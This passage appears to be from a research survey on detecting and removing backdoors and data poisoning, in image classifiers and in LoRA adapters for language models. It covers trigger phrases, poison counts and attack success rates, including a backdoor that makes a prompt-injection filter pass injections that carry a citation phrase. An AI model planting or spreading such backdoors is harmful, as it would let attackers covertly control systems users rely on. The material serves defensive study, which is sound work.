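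A detector can be insensitive to neuron order and still depend on architecture. Huster and colleagues need a separate classifier for each architecture, generally trained on about 50 models, because the models' layers must match in number and size. Their detector therefore cannot score a model with an unseen architecture, whereas ArcGen needs only the model's responses to its queries.

### Whether the results carry over to language models

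Nearly all this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and ArcGen would be hard to apply directly to a large language model. A language model writes open-ended text, whereas an image classifier returns ten or so probabilities for each query. Gradient descent also can't adjust words smoothly as it does pixels, because words are discrete. For film reviews, Xu and colleagues instead tuned the numerical vectors that represent words, which requires access to part of the model. MNTD's AUC on this task was 0.89. Building many full-sized language models would also take far more computation than building ArcGen's 1,536 training models for one dataset, which took 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

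The TrojAI programme covered language models only towards its end. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme settled on weight analysis and trigger inversion as its two main approaches to detection.

Two studies from 2026 test detectors on LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes to a language model's weights. Users often download adapters made by strangers and add them to a standard model. Because the standard model stays fixed, a defender can train many adapters with little compute and examine only the changes.

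*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) summarises each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four weight matrices. Four of the five depend on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions and do not depend on the order of neurons. The fifth measures how heavy-tailed the distribution of individual weight changes is. A logistic regression on these numbers classified every test adapter correctly for three language models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), each with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

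Each language model had its own detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, so the perfect score is not evidence that a detector transfers between models. The most informative measure was also different for each model, and some measures were higher for backdoored adapters in one model but lower in another. The test used the same two triggers as training. Each detector raised no false alarms on its 50 clean test adapters, but with so few adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

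Lelle (2026) tested transfer in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The attacker added the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to the start of some injections in the training data and labelled them benign. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 25 such examples were enough for a 100% attack success rate with 95% clean accuracy.

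Lelle compared two detectors. The first reads the weights and measures how unevenly the size of the changes varies across the parts of the network. The second puts various phrases in front of injections and counts how often the filter then labels them benign. The weight measure gave these results:

| Language model | Adapters tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 34 | 1.00 |
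| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 6 | 0.56 |

On the larger Qwen model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did, and none of the related measures had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama, several related measures separated the six adapters perfectly, but a random score would do so at least one time in 20, and trying several measures makes a lucky result more likely. Even on the original model, a threshold set for one size of adapter missed every backdoor in smaller adapters and flagged every larger clean adapter.

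The behavioural detector transferred better. Thresholds set on the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama, though the Llama test had only four adapters. But the detector's performance depends on the choice of phrases. On the small Qwen model, the AUC was 1.00 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. With a second trigger, written in ordinary English words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely unless the phrases were close to that trigger.

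Lelle also found that the same poisoned phrase produced different backdoors in different language models. The small Qwen model responded to almost any mention of an RFC, a type of internet standards document, but seldom to similar citations of other standards. Llama responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per". ArcGen's same-attack loss is based on the assumption that models with the same planted trigger should give similar answers to the same queries. But a query that mentions an RFC without "per" would activate the backdoor in Qwen and usually not in Llama.

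## Tests of triggers and detectors under domain shift

The detectors in the last section were applied to models unlike those they were trained on. A model's inputs also change once it is in use, which can cause problems for both attackers and defenders. A backdoor learned from one kind of image may not activate on another, and a detector that checks incoming images may mistake images from a new camera for an attack.

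### Whether a trigger works in a new domain

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset cannot know what pictures people will later show to models trained on it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and answers in words, to describe pictures. In the main tests, 5% of the training examples contained triggers. They then counted how often a trigger made the model answer "banana" when shown ordinary photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30K.

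The training data had six altered versions, each with one change. An image generator redrew the pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style, and language models shortened or lengthened either the questions or the answers. To estimate the size of each shift, Liang and colleagues compared how closely CLIP matched the pictures with their texts before and after the change. Redrawing the pictures made the largest difference, and rewriting the answers made very little.

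The table shows attack success rates on COCO for six image triggers after training on redrawn pictures. The second figure in each cell is that rate divided by the rate without a shift, capped at 1. The paper's formula for this ratio has a reversed sign, but its published values match the definition given here.

| Trigger | Expressionist training pictures | Realist training pictures |
|---|---|---|
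| Faint overlay (Blended) | 99.2%, 0.99 | 98.4%, 0.99 |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 7.7%, 0.08 | 14.3%, 0.14 |
| Change to the image's low frequencies | 51.5%, 0.73 | 1.0%, 0.01 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.8%, 0.01 | 0.9%, 0.01 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 32.7%, 0.61 | 7.5%, 0.14 |
| Pattern optimised against the model | 97.4%, 1.00 | 39.9%, 0.52 |

Domain shift weakened most of the backdoors far more than the model's ordinary captioning ability. The model's score on a standard measure of agreement with human captions was about 87 without a shift and 82 to 84 with one, while the patch trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 14% or less.

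Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and do not depend on the particular data or model. The overlay fits this rule well, and so do the warp and the low-frequency trigger, which alter each image according to its content and almost vanished after Realist training. The patch fits less well, because it is as independent of the image as the overlay but failed in both styles. The rule summarises the results reasonably well, but it is not a reliable way to predict new ones because it is based on only six image triggers and one main model.

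In a further test, Liang and colleagues mixed redrawn pictures with original photographs in different proportions. The patch kept a high success rate even when 90% of the training set was redrawn. They infer that a model trained only on redrawn pictures does not separate the patch from the style around it. A small share of original photographs seems to be enough for the model to separate the two. This resembles Case A, in which the attacker had poisoned both domains.

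Text triggers showed a similar pattern. Triggers made of rare symbols still worked when the attacker's questions were longer or shorter than the user's, but a trigger based on writing style was very sensitive to the change. Shifting the answers generally raised attack success rates. Liang and colleagues found that, for several triggers, this shift weakened the match between pictures and answers more on clean inputs than on triggered ones, so the picture's real content competed less with the trigger.

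A backdoor can still be present in a model when its trigger has a low success rate in a new domain. A patch that fails on photographs may still work on Expressionist pictures, so a defender who tests a suspect model in only one domain could miss the backdoor.

### Adapting a model that already has a backdoor

Users often adapt a model to their own domain. In model adaptation, they have the trained model and unlabelled pictures from the new domain, but not the original training data. In *AdaptGuard*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this process removes a backdoor. They poisoned 10% of the original training data, then adapted the models with two common methods. SHOT fine-tunes a model partly on its own predicted labels for the new pictures, and NRC trains it to give similar pictures the same label.

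The table gives accuracy on triggered pictures. The last column shows SHOT's accuracy on clean pictures for comparison.

| Dataset and trigger | Before adaptation | SHOT | NRC | AdaptGuard, then SHOT | SHOT, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, overlay | 0.7% | 16.8% | 11.8% | 61.5% | 88.4% |
| Office, wave pattern | 6.2% | 36.4% | 23.8% | 60.5% | 88.7% |
| OfficeHome, overlay | 1.4% | 30.6% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 71.1% |
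| OfficeHome, wave pattern | 3.1% | 32.3% | 24.2% | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| DomainNet, overlay | 0.4% | 38.7% | 40.9% | 50.2% | 66.3% |
| DomainNet, wave pattern | 0.6% | 55.1% | 45.8% | 61.6% | 66.2% |

Adaptation weakened every backdoor, but most still caused serious damage. These figures differ from attack success rates because a triggered picture can also be assigned to a wrong class other than the target. Sheng and colleagues found that the attack success rate dropped quickly at the start of adaptation, but many of the pictures that were no longer assigned to the target class moved to another wrong class.

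The AdaptGuard defence avoids reusing the suspect model's weights. It trains a new network, starting from ordinary ImageNet weights, to reproduce the suspect model's outputs on the user's own unlabelled pictures. Those pictures contain no triggers, so the new network has little chance to learn how the suspect model responds to triggers. The new network also trains on slightly distorted pictures, chosen to be as misleading as possible, and the distortions grow from zero to full strength during training. The user then adapts the new network instead of the suspect one.

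Copying the outputs seems to provide most of the protection against backdoors. On three tasks with the overlay trigger, SHOT alone classified 43.4%, 4.1% and 54.5% of triggered pictures correctly. Copying without the distorted pictures raised these figures to 56.7%, 56.7% and 64.4%. Adding the distortions raised the first two to 58.3% and 61.6% but lowered the third to 61.1%. With SHOT, the full defence lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

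All these tests use the attacker's original trigger, so they may be too lenient. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that other patterns could still activate backdoors in image classifiers more than 90% of the time after a defence had neutralised the known trigger.

### Poisoned pictures from the new domain

Adaptation can also introduce a backdoor. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) started with clean models and poisoned the unlabelled pictures used to adapt them. The attacker cannot supply false labels, but adaptation methods rely on the model's own predictions. If the triggered pictures all show the target class, those predictions link the trigger to that class.

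The study's defence, DiffAdapt, works as follows:

1. Adapt the model in the usual way, accepting that it may now have a backdoor.
2. Add random noise to each unlabelled picture and measure how much the model's prediction changes.
3. Average these changes over all the pictures that the model assigns to the same class, and use the average as the weight of every picture in that class.
4. Adapt the original model again with these weights.

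A poisoned picture has two features that point to the target class, its real content and the trigger, so noise should affect its prediction less. If predictions change by 0.1 on average in the target class and by 0.4 elsewhere, DiffAdapt gives pictures in the target class a quarter of the usual weight. Every picture in a class gets the same weight, so DiffAdapt does not pick out individual poisoned pictures. It would also give less weight to a clean class that is very easy to recognise.

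Each cell below gives the average attack success rate without a defence, then with DiffAdapt. The computed trigger is a distortion that the attacker derives from a separate model.

| Dataset and trigger | SHOT | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Office, overlay | 47.8%, 30.1% | 77.7%, 31.7% |
| Office, computed | 81.6%, 15.4% | 57.6%, 6.0% |
| OfficeHome, overlay | 80.8%, 69.6% | 86.9%, 66.6% |
| OfficeHome, computed | 75.8%, 2.6% | 48.6%, 1.7% |
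| miniDomainNet, overlay | 45.2%, 19.3% | 50.3%, 32.0% |
| miniDomainNet, computed | 77.5%, 20.2% | 51.4%, 14.5% |

Poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points on average, so a user would be unlikely to notice it. DiffAdapt lowered it by another 1.3 to 3.5 points and doubled the computation. It worked much better against the computed trigger than against the overlay, which still succeeded about two-thirds of the time on OfficeHome. DiffAdapt's effect depends partly on the network. With the same trigger, dataset and adaptation method, it reduced the attack success rate from 87.9% to 37.9% on a larger ResNet, and from 48.4% to 31.8% on a vision transformer.

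The main experiments assume a strong attacker who controls the whole unlabelled dataset and knows its true labels. Knowing the labels did not matter much. When Sheng and colleagues had the attacker rely on CLIP's guesses instead, the computed trigger still succeeded 90.7% of the time on OfficeHome with SHOT, and DiffAdapt reduced this to 7.1%. The number of poisoned pictures mattered more, and the attack weakened as that number fell. Even the full attack altered only a small part of the data, however, because one class makes up about 2.5% of OfficeHome.

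### Poisoning that misdirects alignment

An attacker can also use alignment to harm the user without any trigger. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, studied ordinary domain adaptation. They added mislabelled digits to the labelled domain, equal in number to 10% of the digits in the unlabelled domain. Each was labelled as the next digit, so a 1 was labelled 2. The table shows accuracy in the new domain after training with gradient reversal.

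| Labelled domain and new domain | No poison | Mislabelled digits from the labelled domain | Mislabelled digits from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| Handwritten digits to digits on varied backgrounds | 76.2% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| Postal digits to handwritten digits | 92.7% | 92.1% | 5.8% |

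Guessing would give 10%, so these networks could still tell digits apart but had learned to give almost every digit in the new domain the wrong label. Mislabelled digits from the labelled domain did little harm because many correctly labelled ones outweighed them. Those from the new domain were the only labelled examples there, so no correct labels offset them. To fit the wrong labels, the network placed the new domain's 1s near the labelled domain's 2s. The discriminator could not detect this because the two domains' overall distributions still matched.

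Mehra and colleagues also prove a counterpart to Ben-David's bound. It limits how small the error in the new domain can be:

ε_T(h) ≥ mismatch − ε_S(h) − distance

The mismatch is how often the two domains' labelling rules disagree about the same features Z, and the distance compares the distributions of Z. Where the rules disagree, the classifier h must differ from at least one of them. In the new domain, h can differ from the labelled domain's rule on at most a fraction ε_S(h) plus the distance of inputs, so h must be wrong on the remaining disagreements. If the rules disagree on 95% of inputs, h has an error of 2% in the labelled domain and the distance is 5%, then h is wrong on at least 88% of the new domain. Better alignment raises this minimum error because it reduces the distance.

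Pretrained networks resisted the poison better. On pictures of office objects, accuracy with gradient reversal fell from 84.1% to 59.8% on one task and from 64.7% to 17.6% on another. The second task allowed more poison relative to the labelled data, because the new domain was about five times larger. The main comparison omits ordinary training on the poisoned data. A network trained that way would also learn some of the false labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from alignment itself.

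### Clean inputs that look triggered

A detector that screens incoming pictures usually compares them with clean reference pictures. A triggered picture stands out from these, but so does a clean picture from a new camera. Pichler and colleagues' theorem connecting backdoor detection with out-of-distribution detection suggests this difficulty, because a clean sketch is out of distribution for a detector that has only been given photographs.

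Suppose a detector's scores for familiar clean pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the defender sets the threshold so that 5% of those pictures raise an alarm. If a trigger raises the average score by 3, the detector catches 91% of triggered pictures. If a new camera raises the average score of clean pictures by 1.5, 44% of its clean pictures raise an alarm. The defender could raise the threshold until only 5% of them do, but the detector would then catch only 44% of triggered pictures from the old camera.

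The problem is acute in computer security, where the data keep changing. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) examines models that detect network intrusions and Android malware. It explains that these models gradually become less accurate as new applications and malware appear. Operators have to retrain them on recent samples, which gives an attacker a chance to insert poisoned ones. A defender who rejects every unusual sample would also reject the new malware that the model most needs to learn.

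One method adds noise of different strengths to a sample and examines how the model's outputs shift, since drifting and poisoned samples respond differently. The paper describes the signals as strong but the results as preliminary. It also reports that techniques designed only for drift were not enough to detect adversarial samples, and that techniques designed only for adversarial samples were not enough to detect drift. A defender who runs both kinds of detector still has to decide what to do when both raise an alarm.

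Other detectors look for the part of a picture that controls the prediction. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide a picture into regions, replace one region at a time with plausible background, and treat a changed prediction as a sign of a trigger. Removing the main object can also change the prediction, so they exclude large regions, which are more likely to be that object. This filter depends on how big objects usually are. In a camera-trap picture of a distant animal, the animal may be no larger than a trigger patch, and the detector could flag it and replace it with background.

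Detectors of backdoored models can also perform worse when the models' task changes. For example, ArcGen's AUC fell on models that classify unfamiliar image classes.

### Checking against an outside model

A detector can avoid this problem by checking whether the predicted label fits the picture, rather than whether the picture looks unusual. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check a suspect classifier against a vision-language model such as CLIP. The attacker may have poisoned the suspect model's data, but CLIP was trained on other data, in which the trigger presumably has no relation to the target label, so CLIP can stand in for the clean second domain that a defender usually lacks.

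Their method, PRISM, needs no labelled data and no access to the suspect model's weights. For each incoming picture, it does the following:

1. Get the suspect model's predicted label.
2. Score every class with CLIP. Half the score is the picture's similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The other half is its similarity to the average features of earlier pictures that PRISM accepted as cats.
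3. Compute the margin, exp(s − s′), where s is CLIP's score for the predicted label and s′ is its highest score for any other class. A margin below 1 means that CLIP prefers a different label.
4. Accept the suspect model's label if the margin exceeds a threshold for that class. Otherwise, use CLIP's label instead.
5. If the picture passed, use it to update the class's average features and its threshold.

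The threshold for a class is μ + cσ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of its past margins. The coefficient c is −2 + γ/2, where γ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the margins are. With no skew, if margins for "cat" average 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.97. If CLIP is poor at recognising some traffic sign, its margins might average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.92. PRISM then accepts the suspect model's label for that sign even though CLIP usually scores another label higher, and intervenes only when the margin is much lower than usual.

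PRISM can work even when CLIP, the outside model it uses, is bad at the task. On traffic signs, CLIP is right only 25.1% of the time, but PRISM still reduced the attack success rate from 79.0% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP is good, PRISM reduced the average attack success rate over 11 attacks from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. Using CLIP alone on CIFAR-10 would have given an attack success rate of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 86.7%.

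The next table shows detection and false-alarm rates for four of the attacks: a patch, an overlay, a warp and a reduction in colour depth. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest rate across the four attacks.

| Dataset | CLIP's own accuracy | Triggered pictures caught | False alarms on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 98.8–100% | 3.0–4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 100% | 9.3–11.3% |
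| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8% | 95.0–99.0% | 8.2–12.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 43.6% | 93.3–100% | 4.9–5.5% |
| Traffic signs | 25.1% | 93.9–100% | 1.9–12.3% |

In the third column, Xu and colleagues count only successful attacks. In the last column, they count only clean pictures that the suspect model had classified correctly. False-alarm rates do not rise consistently as CLIP's accuracy falls. But a false alarm does more harm where CLIP is less accurate, because CLIP's label replaces the correct one. If one picture in 1,000 has a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 100 false alarms for every picture with a trigger.

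Tests on 17 datasets with three attacks gave attack success rates of at most 6.7%. The summary appears to attach some results to the wrong dataset. For example, it lists the undefended model's accuracy on handwritten digits as 69.2%, but the detailed results list it as 99.5%. Regardless of which dataset each row belongs to, CLIP was more accurate than the suspect model in ten of the 17 rows. Clean accuracy rose by up to 33 points in those rows, but a defender could have used CLIP instead of the suspect model.

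PRISM's lead over other defences is also smaller than the averages suggest. On traffic signs, the defence Refine had an average attack success rate of 11.0%, about three times PRISM's, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 97.7%. Nearly all of Refine's average came from two attacks that leave the training images unaltered. Against the other nine attacks, its success rate never exceeded 1.3%, while PRISM's reached 9.9%.

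### Where the outside model lacks the knowledge

CLIP, a general checker, has limits on medical images. Xu and colleagues tested it on microscope pictures of tissue, which it classifies with 53.7% accuracy. They also tried QuiltNet, a vision-language model trained on such pictures, which classifies them with 75.2% accuracy. To represent a specialist model from an untrusted source, they gave QuiltNet the same backdoor as the suspect classifier.

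| Checker | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CLIP | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Backdoored QuiltNet, itself checked by CLIP | 95.8% | 4.5% |

CLIP stopped the attack but raised the error rate on clean images from 1.3% to 12.1%, which would be hard to accept in diagnosis. QuiltNet had the relevant knowledge but gave the same answer as the suspect model whenever the trigger appeared. Using CLIP to check QuiltNet, and QuiltNet to check the classifier, combined the strengths of both, but the clean error rate was still 4.2%, about three times the rate without a defence.

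The outside model must be independent of the attacker as well as knowledgeable. In tests on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues put backdoors in CLIP as well as the suspect model. Using a different trigger in CLIP did almost no harm. Neither did using the same trigger with a different target label, because CLIP's predictions then still differed from the suspect model's. When both the trigger and the target were the same, the attack success rate was 100%. They argue that an attacker would rarely manage to tamper with both models in this way.

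Two models can also share a weakness that nobody planted. CLIP can read text in pictures, and when the name of the target class appeared in the corner, CLIP alone predicted that class 60.1% of the time. The attack success rate against PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. Comparing each picture with the average features of earlier ones probably limited the damage, since a frog with the word "plane" on it does not look much like the planes PRISM has accepted.

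PRISM depends on those averages to adapt to a new task. For patches and overlays on traffic signs, turning off the updates raised the attack success rate from 1.3% to 32.9%. Leaving out the average features lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 86.1%.

The false-alarm rates above come from the same datasets that the suspect models were trained on, so they do not reflect a change of domain during use, which could raise them considerably. If a new camera makes CLIP less certain about every class, many clean pictures will fall below the thresholds, and PRISM does not learn from pictures it rejects. This rule helps against an attacker. When more than 90% of incoming pictures had triggers, the attack success rate stayed below 20%. But the rule also prevents PRISM from learning from the clean pictures it rejects in the new domain, and even the pictures it accepts change the averages slowly. Once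 PRISM has accepted 10,000 pictures of a class, another 100 account for only 1% of that class's average.

### Activation-based detectors in language models

A defender can examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A simple detector averages the activations for some triggered texts and, separately, for some clean ones. It then scores a new text by how far its activations lie in the direction from the clean average to the triggered average.

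That direction can reflect the backdoor's effect on the model, but also the trigger's wording and any difference in subject between the two sets of texts. Only the backdoor's effect could help detect a trigger the defender has never encountered. Randomly splitting the texts into training and test sets cannot separate these influences, because the same trigger and task appear in both. A proper test must hold out whole triggers and tasks, as domain generalisation holds out whole domains.

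With Lelle's adapters, the same poisoned phrase produced different backdoors in different models, so even a single trigger may not give a detector the same internal signal in two models.
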